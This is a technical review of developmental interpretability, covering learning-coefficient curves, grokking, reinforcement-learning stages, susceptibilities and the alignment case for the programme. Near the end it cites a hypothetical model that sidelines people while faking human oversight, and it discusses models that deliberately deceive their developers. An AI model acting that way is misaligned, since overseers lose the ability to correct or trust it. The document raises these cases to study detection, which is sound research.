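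This is good evidence that the LLC curve responds to real changes inside the network, but weaker evidence that the stage boundaries are special, because the researchers searched for changes after finding the stages, and a network changes in many ways over thousands of steps. They describe the link to Bayesian learning as an analogy, and they assume the Bayesian transitions without identifying regions of parameter space, computing their free energies or predicting a critical sample size.

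The estimated LLC also fell during the third stage of the language model and the two long late stages of the regression transformer, which is a problem for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If a new region has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the two leading terms of the free energy favour it at every sample size, so only the neglected constants could produce a transition. Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering the LLC at constant loss lowers the free energy, but they regard a full explanation as an open problem. As discussed earlier, the estimates at checkpoints could also be wrong.

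### A solution that appears and then fades

The Bayesian account makes a more specific prediction when an experimenter can change the complexity of one of two competing solutions. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each input sequence contained 16 noisy examples of a linear function, and the transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. The functions came from either a fixed set of M possibilities, with M between 1 and 32,768, or an unlimited set.

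A transformer with 2.65 million parameters can solve this task either by memorising the M functions and working out which of them best fit the examples, or by using ridge regression, a standard method that also works for functions outside the set. Memorising always gives a lower loss on the training distribution when M is finite, but the advantage shrinks as M grows.

When M was small, the networks went straight to memorising. When M was between 16 and 128, they first approached ridge regression and later abandoned it, so their loss on new functions fell and then rose. When M was 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

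Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off between loss and LLC. For small M, the memorising solution should have both lower loss and lower LLC than the ridge solution. For intermediate M, it has lower loss but higher LLC, so the simpler ridge solution should come first. To test this, they estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. The LLC of the memorising networks rose with M and passed that of the ridge networks at about the value of M where the temporary ridge solution began to appear.

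This test is more demanding than looking for a staircase, because the crossing could have happened at a value of M unrelated to the change in behaviour. But it compares networks at the end of training, and the network that represents ridge regression was trained on a different data distribution from the networks that only passed near that solution. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks also stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which surprised the researchers and may mean that those networks memorised imperfectly.

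Carroll and colleagues estimated the losses and local learning coefficients (LLCs) but not a critical sample size, and they assumed that the lower-order terms cancel. They also extended the trade-off from sample size n to training time by analogy. The Bayesian theory predicts that memorising eventually replaces ridge regression for every finite M, but this did not happen above M = 362. They suggest several possible reasons, including too little training, limited capacity and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. Other researchers have explained a similar temporary solution in classification without the LLC, by assuming that the network acquires it faster.

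### Grokking on a fixed dataset

In grokking, a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples, although the number of examples, n, stays fixed. If the memorising and generalising solutions fit the training data about equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC throughout training, so the delay must come from SGD's dynamics.

Cullen and colleagues accept this and use the theory only to ask which solution the posterior favours. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and squared activations on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The estimated LLC rose to a peak after the networks had memorised the training set, then fell as accuracy on new examples improved. The sum of the loss's curvatures followed the same path at first, but began to rise again after the networks had generalised, while the LLC continued to fall.

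Their exact formulas support the explanation less well than these curves do. For a prime p and K neurons, the memorising solution has a coefficient between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, while the generalising solution has K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, that gives at most 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising, but the explanation needs the generalising solution to have the lower coefficient. The two values are hard to compare because the first formula treats the input layer as frozen and the second does not. The generalising solution would have the lower coefficient if about two-thirds or more of the neurons were redundant, but Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC of the trained networks grows in proportion to K, which they interpret as a sign that the extra neurons are not redundant.

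Lakkapragada tried to predict how long grokking takes by analogy with chemical reactions, whose duration depends exponentially on an energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and Lakkapragada compared the delay in each with the estimated change in free energy. The trend had the expected direction, but the fit was poor. In 60 toy models of superposition, the slope was upward or downward depending on the method of detecting transitions, so Lakkapragada calls that result inconclusive. A poor fit is not surprising, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states rather than the difference in energy between them. Lakkapragada leaves estimating barriers to future work.

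### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the network's own behaviour determines which data it sees. Elliott and colleagues, whose version of the free energy formula uses regret instead of loss, treat each whole episode as one example. To relate the theory to training, they set n to the number of episodes seen so far, which is the batch size times the number of gradient steps. They say the relation between their posterior and the results of SGD is an open question.

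Their test used an agent, a "mouse", that moves around an 11 × 11 grid to find cheese. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner with probability 0.4 and otherwise anywhere in the grid. The agents usually passed through three phases:

1. They moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
2. They took a shortest route to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way.
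3. They went straight to the cheese.

Across 25 trained networks, the mean LLC estimate was 28 (SD 6) in the first phase, 126 (SD 47) in the second and 329 (SD 85) in the third. Because the grid has only 14,520 possible states, Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly. It fell sharply at each transition. The LLC estimates drifted down during the last phase, although the policy hardly changed.

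The theory correctly predicted that regret would fall and the LLC would rise. Elliott and colleagues estimated the coefficients but did not sample the posterior or calculate when its transitions would happen. Their theorem also requires a variance condition that holds automatically only at optimal policies and must be checked for others, such as those in the first two phases.

The timing of the phases also does little to distinguish a Bayesian explanation from one based on gradient size. When the agent discounted future rewards less, it lost less return by taking a roundabout route, and the second phase began later or never appeared. The formula for n_cr predicts a delay when the drop in regret is smaller, but a smaller drop also tends to come with a smaller gradient, which would slow any method of gradient descent.

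An agent whose training stopped in the second phase would head for the corner instead of the cheese. Elliott and colleagues see this as a small example of the simple but misaligned solutions that the posterior can favour.

### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

Gradient descent can also produce stages without any posterior. The clearest case is a deep linear network that starts from very small weights. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) set out the equations in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. The target is a matrix, which we can split into separate modes, each with a strength s (its singular value). Let w be the strength with which a two-layer network has learned one mode. With very small steps, aligned modes and balanced layers, w follows

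dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

While w is tiny, it grows like e^(2st), so the network learns strong modes first. It has learned half of a mode at time

t = (1/(2s)) log(s/w(0) − 1)

where w(0) is the starting value. Until then the mode contributes almost nothing, and the network sits near a saddle point at which it computes only the stronger modes. The loss stays on a plateau, drops when the next mode appears and reaches another plateau, which is why researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

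Each new mode raises the rank of the matrix that the network computes, and so increases the number of constrained directions. The loss would therefore fall in steps while the LLC rose in steps. This account thus predicts the same pattern that supports the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

In simulations by Corlouer and colleagues, SGD learned the modes in the same order as full-batch gradient descent but took longer. Assuming balance and alignment, they reduce SGD to a separate stochastic equation for each mode. The noise along a mode is strongest shortly before the network has fully learned it, and vanishes afterwards if the training labels have no noise. The main predictions held qualitatively in simulations without the two assumptions.

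The saddle-to-saddle account also has limits. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has proved that deeper networks follow saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the account as most applicable early in training and in simple settings, and cites work that explains grokking as a phase transition involving many neurons at once. In linear networks, saddle-to-saddle dynamics only make the solution more complex, so they do not explain the decreases in the LLC that Hoogland and colleagues observed.

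### Observations that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that simple solutions come before complex ones, so more staircases will not settle the question. They disagree about timing.

Take a two-layer linear network that learns a 10 × 10 matrix with modes of strength 1, 0.5 and 0.25, where the outputs have noise of variance 1 and each mode starts at one millionth. Learning a mode of strength s lowers the loss by s²/2. A 10 × 10 matrix of rank r has a learning coefficient of 10r − r²/2, so the three modes add 9.5, 8.5 and 7.5. (The coefficients are those of networks limited to each rank, because in the full network the intermediate solutions are saddle points.)

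| Strength of mode | Time at which gradient descent has learned half of it | Critical sample size from the free energy formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 409 |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 1,800 |

The order is the same in both columns, but from the first row to the last, training time grows by a factor of 3.6 and the critical sample size by a factor of 21. Measuring how the delay depends on the size of the improvement would therefore distinguish the accounts, even without knowing how to convert steps into examples.

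The initial weights give another test. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that the time training spends near each saddle grows logarithmically with the inverse of the initial scale. The posterior has no starting point, but we can treat the distribution of initial weights, with variance σ², as its prior. This prior adds about s/σ² to the free energy of a mode, so for small σ² the critical sample size grows roughly in proportion to 1/σ², much faster than logarithmically.

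The order in which a network's parts are learned can even differ between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior. Suppose a network has two separate parts. Part A learns a 100 × 100 matrix with a single mode of strength 1, and part B learns one number, 0.5. Gradient descent learns A first, at time 6.9, and B at 13.1. Learning A adds 99.5 to the learning coefficient, so its critical sample size is about 1,450. B adds only 0.5, and its critical sample size is around 9, which is too small for the formula to be accurate but clearly smaller than A's. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis still holds here, because the posterior comes to favour "A only" over "nothing learned" at n = 1,450, although it moved to B at a much smaller n. A version of the hypothesis that also required the transitions to happen in the same order would fail.

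In a transformer, where the modes are unknown, the simplest test is to change the batch size. If the number of examples seen plays the role of n, doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate should halve the number of steps to each transition. If the weights are escaping from saddle points, the number of steps should stay about the same, apart from the effect of the noise. The language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained finished its first stage at about 900 steps. With twice the batch size, it should finish that stage at about 450 steps under the Bayesian account and at about 900 under the saddle-to-saddle account.

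## Which theorems developmental interpretability relies on

Most tools in developmental interpretability do not depend on whether training stages are Bayesian phase transitions. Sometimes a theorem from singular learning theory applies directly to the quantity researchers compute. More often, they base a measurement on a theorem but make it under conditions the theorem does not cover, so only experiments can show whether the measurement is useful. At other times they use the theory as an analogy, for example by treating training steps as the sample size n.

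### Curves of the learning coefficient over training

Two theorems motivate tracking the LLC during training. The free energy formula for a ball around a local minimum shows why the coefficient matters to a Bayesian learner, and Watanabe's theorem on WBIC shows why an average loss at β = 1/log n can estimate it. Both assume a local minimum of the population loss, relatively finite variance and a sample size that tends to infinity. The theorems do not guarantee the LLC values measured during training, because a checkpoint in the middle of training is rarely a minimum and researchers often sample at an nβ far below the n/log n in Watanabe's theorem.

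Without the theorems, the formula for λ̂ would still give nβ times the average rise in loss when noise perturbs the weights near w*. That is a reasonable measure of how tightly the loss constrains the weights, and changes in λ̂ over training would still coincide with changes inside transformers. But researchers could no longer interpret 2λ as an effective number of parameters, or relate λ to Bayesian prediction error and code length.

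### Restricting the weights and the data

The LLC is a single number for a whole network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, by George Wang and colleagues, introduced versions for one part of a network or one kind of data.

The weight-refined coefficient allows only the weights of one component to vary, such as an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens), and keeps all other weights at their trained values. The data-refined coefficient uses the loss on other data, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two. Let v be the weights of the head, u all the other weights, u* and v* their trained values, and L' the loss on the chosen data. V(ε) is the volume of settings v near v* for which L'(u*, v) is within ε of L'(u*, v*), and the refined coefficient is the exponent of ε in the rate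 at which V(ε) shrinks as ε approaches 0. To estimate it, the sampler changes only v and draws its batches from the chosen data.

Freezing u at u* defines a smaller model. Watanabe's theorems can apply to it, but they describe a Bayesian learner who already knows u* and learns only v. The learning coefficients of the parts do not add up to the coefficient of the whole. In the model y = abx with a true slope of 2, at a = 1 and b = 2, each parameter alone has a coefficient of 1/2, and the two together also have 1/2. If the true slope is 0, then at a = b = 0 each parameter alone has a coefficient of 0, because changing only one has no effect, but the two together have 1/2.

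Data refinement departs further from the theory, because weights trained on a mixture of texts seldom minimise the loss on code alone. The loss on code then has a nonzero gradient at w*, and the definition of the local learning coefficient fails, as it does at any point that is not a minimum. In practice, a strong pull toward w* limits the error. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a gradient of size 1 lowers the estimate by at most 3.

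Wang and colleagues studied the small language model whose five training stages the previous section described. It has 16 attention heads in two layers. They estimated a weight-refined curve over training for each head and grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, which used no information about what the heads do. The groups matched a classification by function:

- previous-token heads
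- a current-token head
- induction heads
- multigram heads, which memorise common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps

Among the second-layer heads, those that had memorised more sequences ended training with higher coefficients. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower ones.

On code, the second-layer multigram heads had lower coefficients and the induction heads higher ones, as Wang and colleagues had predicted from how often code repeats names and syntax. The two induction heads had almost equal coefficients on ordinary text, but on code one was clearly higher. The researchers inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code, then ablated each head by replacing its output with an average value. Ablating the supposed code specialist did the most harm to predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

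The researchers also used a one-layer transformer to generate the data. It can predict only simple token sequences, so the coefficient on its output shows how much a head contributes to predicting such sequences. Late in training, this coefficient fell for the first-layer multigram heads relative to the coefficient on ordinary text. The researchers suspected that these heads had begun to pass information to the second layer for more complex sequences. To test this, they used sentences containing brackets and altered only the signal from the first-layer heads to a bracket-matching head in the second layer. With nested brackets, the loss under this alteration rose at the point in training where they expected the heads' role to change.

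This is good evidence that refined coefficients are useful for research, because the estimates led the researchers to a circuit they had not known about, which other methods then supported. It does not test the theorems. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing the whole curves. They also compared the coefficients with a simpler measure, the sum of the loss's curvatures. This measure was easier to tune and separated some of the same groups, but its curves were noisier and harder to interpret.

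### An identity that holds at any sample size

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how the posterior average of some quantity in a neural network responds to a small change in the data distribution. The paper calls this response a susceptibility, by analogy with the way a magnet's magnetisation responds to a small change in the external field.

Let ψ(w) be the quantity of interest. Suppose that a change of size δ in the data turns the loss L(w) into L(w) + δD(w). If a fraction δ of the training text gives way to code, for example, D is the loss on code minus the loss on the original text. The distribution over weights is then

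p_δ(w) = exp(−nβ(L(w) + δD(w))) φ(w) / Z_δ

where φ is the prior and Z_δ is the normalising integral. Write ⟨ψ⟩ for the average of ψ under this distribution at δ = 0.

1. The average at a general δ is the integral of ψ exp(−nβ(L + δD)) φ, divided by Z_δ.
2. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβD. At δ = 0, the integral in step 1 therefore changes at the rate −nβ⟨ψD⟩ Z_0.
3. For the same reason, Z_δ changes at the rate −nβ⟨D⟩ Z_0.
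4. The quotient rule combines the two rates into −nβ⟨ψD⟩ + nβ⟨ψ⟩⟨D⟩.

The last expression is −nβ times a covariance:

d⟨ψ⟩/dδ = −nβ Cov(ψ, D)

Baker and colleagues divide by nβ and define the susceptibility as −Cov(ψ, D). A researcher can therefore predict the response to new data by sampling around the current weights and recording how ψ and D vary together, without sampling on the new data.

This derivation only requires the averages to be finite and smooth enough to differentiate. It does not assume a large n, an analytic loss or relatively finite variance, or that w* is a minimum. The prior φ can be the Gaussian that keeps the sampler near w*, so the identity is exact for the localised distribution around any checkpoint, at any γ and β.

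In practice, the sampler must also draw from the right distribution, and that distribution must be worth measuring. Baker and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, which confine each weight to a standard deviation of at most 0.058 around its trained value. The pull stays centred on the trained weights w* when the data change, so the identity describes a network held close to those weights. Retraining on the new data could move the network much farther.

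The identity also gives only the slope at δ = 0. Suppose the loss is L(w) = w²/2, the new data change it to (1 + δ)w²/2, and ψ is the old loss. Without a pull, the average of ψ is 1/(2nβ(1 + δ)). The slope predicts that this average falls by 10% for δ = 0.1 and by 100% for δ = 1, but it actually falls by 9.1% and 50%.

A local sampler can miss a larger effect altogether. If the posterior has a share P of its probability in region A and 1 − P in region B, the full covariance contains the term

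P(1 − P)(ψ_A − ψ_B)(D_A − D_B)

where the subscripts mark averages within each region. This term describes probability moving from one region to the other. A sampler that starts in A and stays there never measures it, so local susceptibilities give no warning that a change in the data would make the posterior switch to a different solution.

### What the susceptibilities of attention heads measure

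For ψ, Baker and colleagues used the rise in loss when one attention head's weights vary and all other weights stay fixed. For D, they used the loss on a single token in its context minus the average loss. This gives each head a susceptibility for each token. They interpret a negative value, relative to the head's average, as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses the token. The value depends on context. For one head, the token "to" usually had a positive susceptibility in ordinary English sentences and a negative one inside a LaTeX command.

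They calculated these values for the same 16 heads, on 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen collections of text. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation between tokens. The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, with all heads contributing about equally. The second accounted for less than 2% in either layer, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the others in four independent training runs. The third was loosely related to matching brackets.

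Baker and colleagues read the first component as a sign that the network has learned where words begin and end, because word endings were mostly positive and word beginnings negative. Their estimator suggests another reason for its size. Let E_C be an average in which only the head's weights vary, and E an average in which all the weights vary. Up to a constant factor for each head, the estimated susceptibility is

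E_C[ψ] × (E[D] − E_C[D]) − Cov_C(ψ, D)

where Cov_C is the covariance when only the head varies. E[D] is the same for every head, and E_C[ψ] is a single number for each head. Varying all 3 million weights should change the loss on a token far more than varying one head does, so E[D] probably dominates and gives every head nearly the same pattern across tokens. The first component may then mostly show which predictions are fragile when the whole network is perturbed. Repeating the analysis with Cov_C alone would test this. The second component is harder to explain this way, since it depends on differences between heads.

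Baker and colleagues also motivate the method theoretically by showing that the table of susceptibilities is a product of two matrices. One describes how the datasets differ in their underlying patterns, and the other describes how each head responds to each pattern. This follows from the linearity of covariance under their assumptions about the change in the data. But the same table has many other factorisations, and principal component analysis gives the one with uncorrelated components. These components may not be the patterns, so the theory doesn't justify using principal component analysis to find them.

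Susceptibilities are only loosely tied to Watanabe's theory. They have been described as a kind of rate of change of the refined LLC, but when the data change, the LLC estimate uses the new loss. ψ therefore depends on δ, and the derivative of the estimate includes the average of dψ/dδ in addition to the covariance. In the example with (1 + δ)w²/2, the estimate is 1/2 for every δ, so its derivative is zero and the extra term exactly cancels the nonzero covariance. The covariance measures how the loss on the old data responds when the learner receives new data.

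*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses the 16 susceptibilities of each token as coordinates and plots the tokens in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar points near one another. The researchers call the resulting shape the rainbow serpent. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) looks for clusters of tokens in the same kind of space. The maps and clusters rely on no theorem beyond the covariance identity, so their value depends on whether the groups are meaningful.

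Baker and colleagues estimate that covering all 384 attention heads of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 per checkpoint, so cost is not the main obstacle to studying larger models. They consider it an open question whether the analysis will reveal equally clear structure at that scale.

### Predicting what new data will do

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested whether a susceptibility can guide the choice of training data. Their first network, a transformer with 15 million parameters, learned to generate 16 × 16 grids of occupied and empty sites. To make the training grids, they occupied each site at random with a probability between 0.35 and 0.6 and kept only grids that percolate, meaning a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top.

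The researchers isolated the part of the susceptibility that comes from critical sites, which must be occupied for the grid to percolate, given the sites already generated. This part was positive at every occupation probability and largest at the lowest, so they inferred that sparse grids would teach percolation faster. When they retrained the network on data weighted towards sparse grids, it learned to complete percolating grids faster, and weighting towards dense grids slowed it down. The loss and the size of its gradient were less clear guides to this choice of data.

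This is a real prediction about retraining, because a local identity does not guarantee it. But it is a single prediction about a direction, and a person might have guessed it, since a sparse grid has few alternative paths and each site on a path matters more.

Their second network predicts how 64 colliding particles will move. Its data had no natural parameter to vary, so the researchers gave more weight to states with a larger total collision force. For this change, D(w) is the covariance across states between the collision force and the network's loss. Early in training, the attention heads' susceptibility was positive, so weighting the data towards collisions would have raised the heads' average loss. The heads' susceptibility turned negative at about the time the network learned to predict collisions. The susceptibility of the whole network showed no clear change, so the result depended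 on choosing the right component.

Hitchcock and colleagues write the covariance identity with an added correction of order 1/n. This correction can arise only if ψ changes with the data, as it does in the percolation experiment, where ψ is the loss at the occupation probability under study. The correction need not be negligible, since in the example with (1 + δ)w²/2 the covariance falls as 1/n², faster than the correction they allow for. They also did not systematically study how their results depend on the sampler's settings.

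Bayesian influence functions also apply the identity. They measure how the loss on one example responds when another, in the training set, is given slightly more weight, and this response is again minus a covariance. Classical influence functions need the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which does not exist at a singular minimum, but the covariance can be computed without it. The loss kernel applies the same idea to many pairs of examples at once. Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* shows a loss kernel matrix for an image classifier, in which related categories of animal lie close together.

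Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call the reverse task, choosing data to produce a desired structure, "patterning". *Patterning* (2026) compares seven small language models. One is the original 3-million-parameter model, two have a particular feature of the susceptibility map stunted or enlarged, and four were trained with different amounts of weight on induction patterns. The largest differences in susceptibility were the expected ones. However, extra weight on induction patterns mainly changed how quickly the induction susceptibilities rose during training and had little effect on their size. The identity covers only small changes around fixed weights, so evidence about retraining has to come from experiments.

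### The map from tools to theorems

| Tool | Result it relies on | Conditions in doubt | What remains without the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC curve over training | Free energy formula and WBIC theorem | Local minimum, large n, relatively finite variance | A measure of how much random perturbations raise the loss |
| Weight-refined LLC | The same theorems, with the other weights frozen | The same | The same measure for one component |
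| Data-refined LLC | The same theorems, for a learner who sees the chosen data | The same, and the weights rarely minimise the loss on those data | The same measure on the chosen data |
| Susceptibilities, Bayesian influence functions and the loss kernel | Covariance identity | Accurate sampling, and a local distribution that resembles retraining | Correlations between losses when the weights vary |
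| Principal components and maps of susceptibilities | Covariance identity | Whether components or clusters match patterns in the data | A description of which heads and tokens behave alike |
| Patterning | Covariance identity, for small changes | Retraining can change the weights greatly | The results of the retraining experiments |
| Training stages as Bayesian transitions | Free energy formula, by analogy | Training steps as sample size | A way to divide training into periods |

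### The argument about alignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers cannot reliably align advanced AI without understanding how data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. Instruction tuning, which uses examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences, shape that structure only indirectly, through the training data. They worry that a model may learn simple shortcuts and other patterns that its developers never meant to teach. In one of their examples, a model learns from its data that people make comparatively poor decisions, then sidelines them while keeping up the appearance of human oversight.

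The argument behind developmental interpretability links the data to the shape of the loss, that shape to the course of training, training to the structure inside the model, and that structure to the model's behaviour. Some of these links are much better supported than others.

**Data and the shape of the loss.** For a given architecture, the data distribution determines the population loss, so this link holds by definition.

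Under Watanabe's conditions, the free energy formula implies that a simpler region with a higher loss can hold most of a Bayesian learner's posterior at finite sample size n. Researchers hypothesize that SGD behaves the same way, but the evidence is mixed.

Researchers have measured the link between data and internal structure in small models, for example with refined coefficients and in the patterning experiments. In deep linear networks, the equations show which parts of the data the network learns first.

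**Internal structure and geometry.** Hoogland calls the hypothesis that the geometry of the loss reflects the algorithms a model has learned "structural Bayesianism". The attention-head results support it in one small model. If the hypothesis holds, geometry might distinguish two models that behave identically in training, which tests of behaviour cannot do. But models can differ in geometry without differing in behaviour, as Muta and Imaizumi's example showed. Hoogland's most ambitious hope is for a correspondence between singularities and programs, like the one between proofs and programs in logic, but so far this is only an analogy.

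**Internal structure and behaviour on new data.** Watanabe's theorem applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, on new examples from the training distribution. Susceptibilities add a first-order correction for small shifts in the data, and Hoogland hopes that a few higher-order terms will be enough for larger ones. Alignment researchers worry most about large shifts, such as when a model that behaved well in training gains real power and behaves differently. These corrections may not be accurate for shifts that large, and a local sampler would not detect a switch to another region of parameter space, however many terms were included.

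Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, because its examples are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

They also answer the objection that trial and error will be enough. They note that engineers built steam engines without a theory of heat but needed thermodynamics once pressures rose and boilers began to explode. Hoogland's account weakens the comparison, because a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests after a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, decades before the theory came. The history suggests that theory eventually helps, but it gives no reason to expect that singular learning theory is the right theory or that it will arrive in time.

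### Reservations and replies

Some alignment researchers accept that the theory makes correct predictions about small networks but doubt that it is useful. They say that in the published examples, testing the network at each checkpoint would have been enough to find out what it had learned. They also doubt that phase transitions are worth studying in large models, where many transitions probably overlap and the total loss averages over all of them.

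Researchers in the programme reply that the early experiments had to study networks whose structure they could check independently because the purpose was to validate the measurements. They offer the refined coefficients as a way to handle overlapping transitions, since a change can be visible in the curve for one head but not in the curve for the whole network. One of them adds that the free energy formula led them to predict stages in which the LLC falls while the loss barely changes, before they observed such stages in transformers. This is a fair argument for using the theory to decide what to measure, although the formula does not explain why SGD enters those stages when it does.

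A sceptic in the same exchange said that a notable improvement in predicting how a model will behave, even in a limited set of cases, would be persuasive. The researchers suggested that findings about instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback would be a suitable test. The percolation experiment has the right form, because a measurement on one network predicted the effect of different training data. However, the task was synthetic, and the prediction was about the speed of learning, not how a model generalises.

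A more sympathetic reviewer considers developmental interpretability one of the most interesting alignment programmes but would put generalisation at its centre instead of phase transitions. This reviewer sees two gaps in the theory. The theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, which no computer can carry out for a large network, so it needs a version for SGD or another practical algorithm. Perhaps some geometric quantity determines how quickly such an algorithm converges, as the learning coefficient determines how much data a Bayesian learner needs. The theory also doesn't explain what makes neural networks special among singular models, which is close to Skalse's criticism.

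Another reservation is that nobody has the internals of a model that deliberately deceives its developers, so researchers cannot easily check whether a method that reads internal structure would work on one. Supporters of the programme see this as a reason to want theory, because experiments that confirm a general theory, unlike isolated experiments, support conclusions about untested cases. That argument is strong where an experiment tests the theorem itself, as with exact coefficients in deep linear networks. It is much weaker for language models, where researchers have shown that a measurement is informative but have not checked the theorem's conditions.
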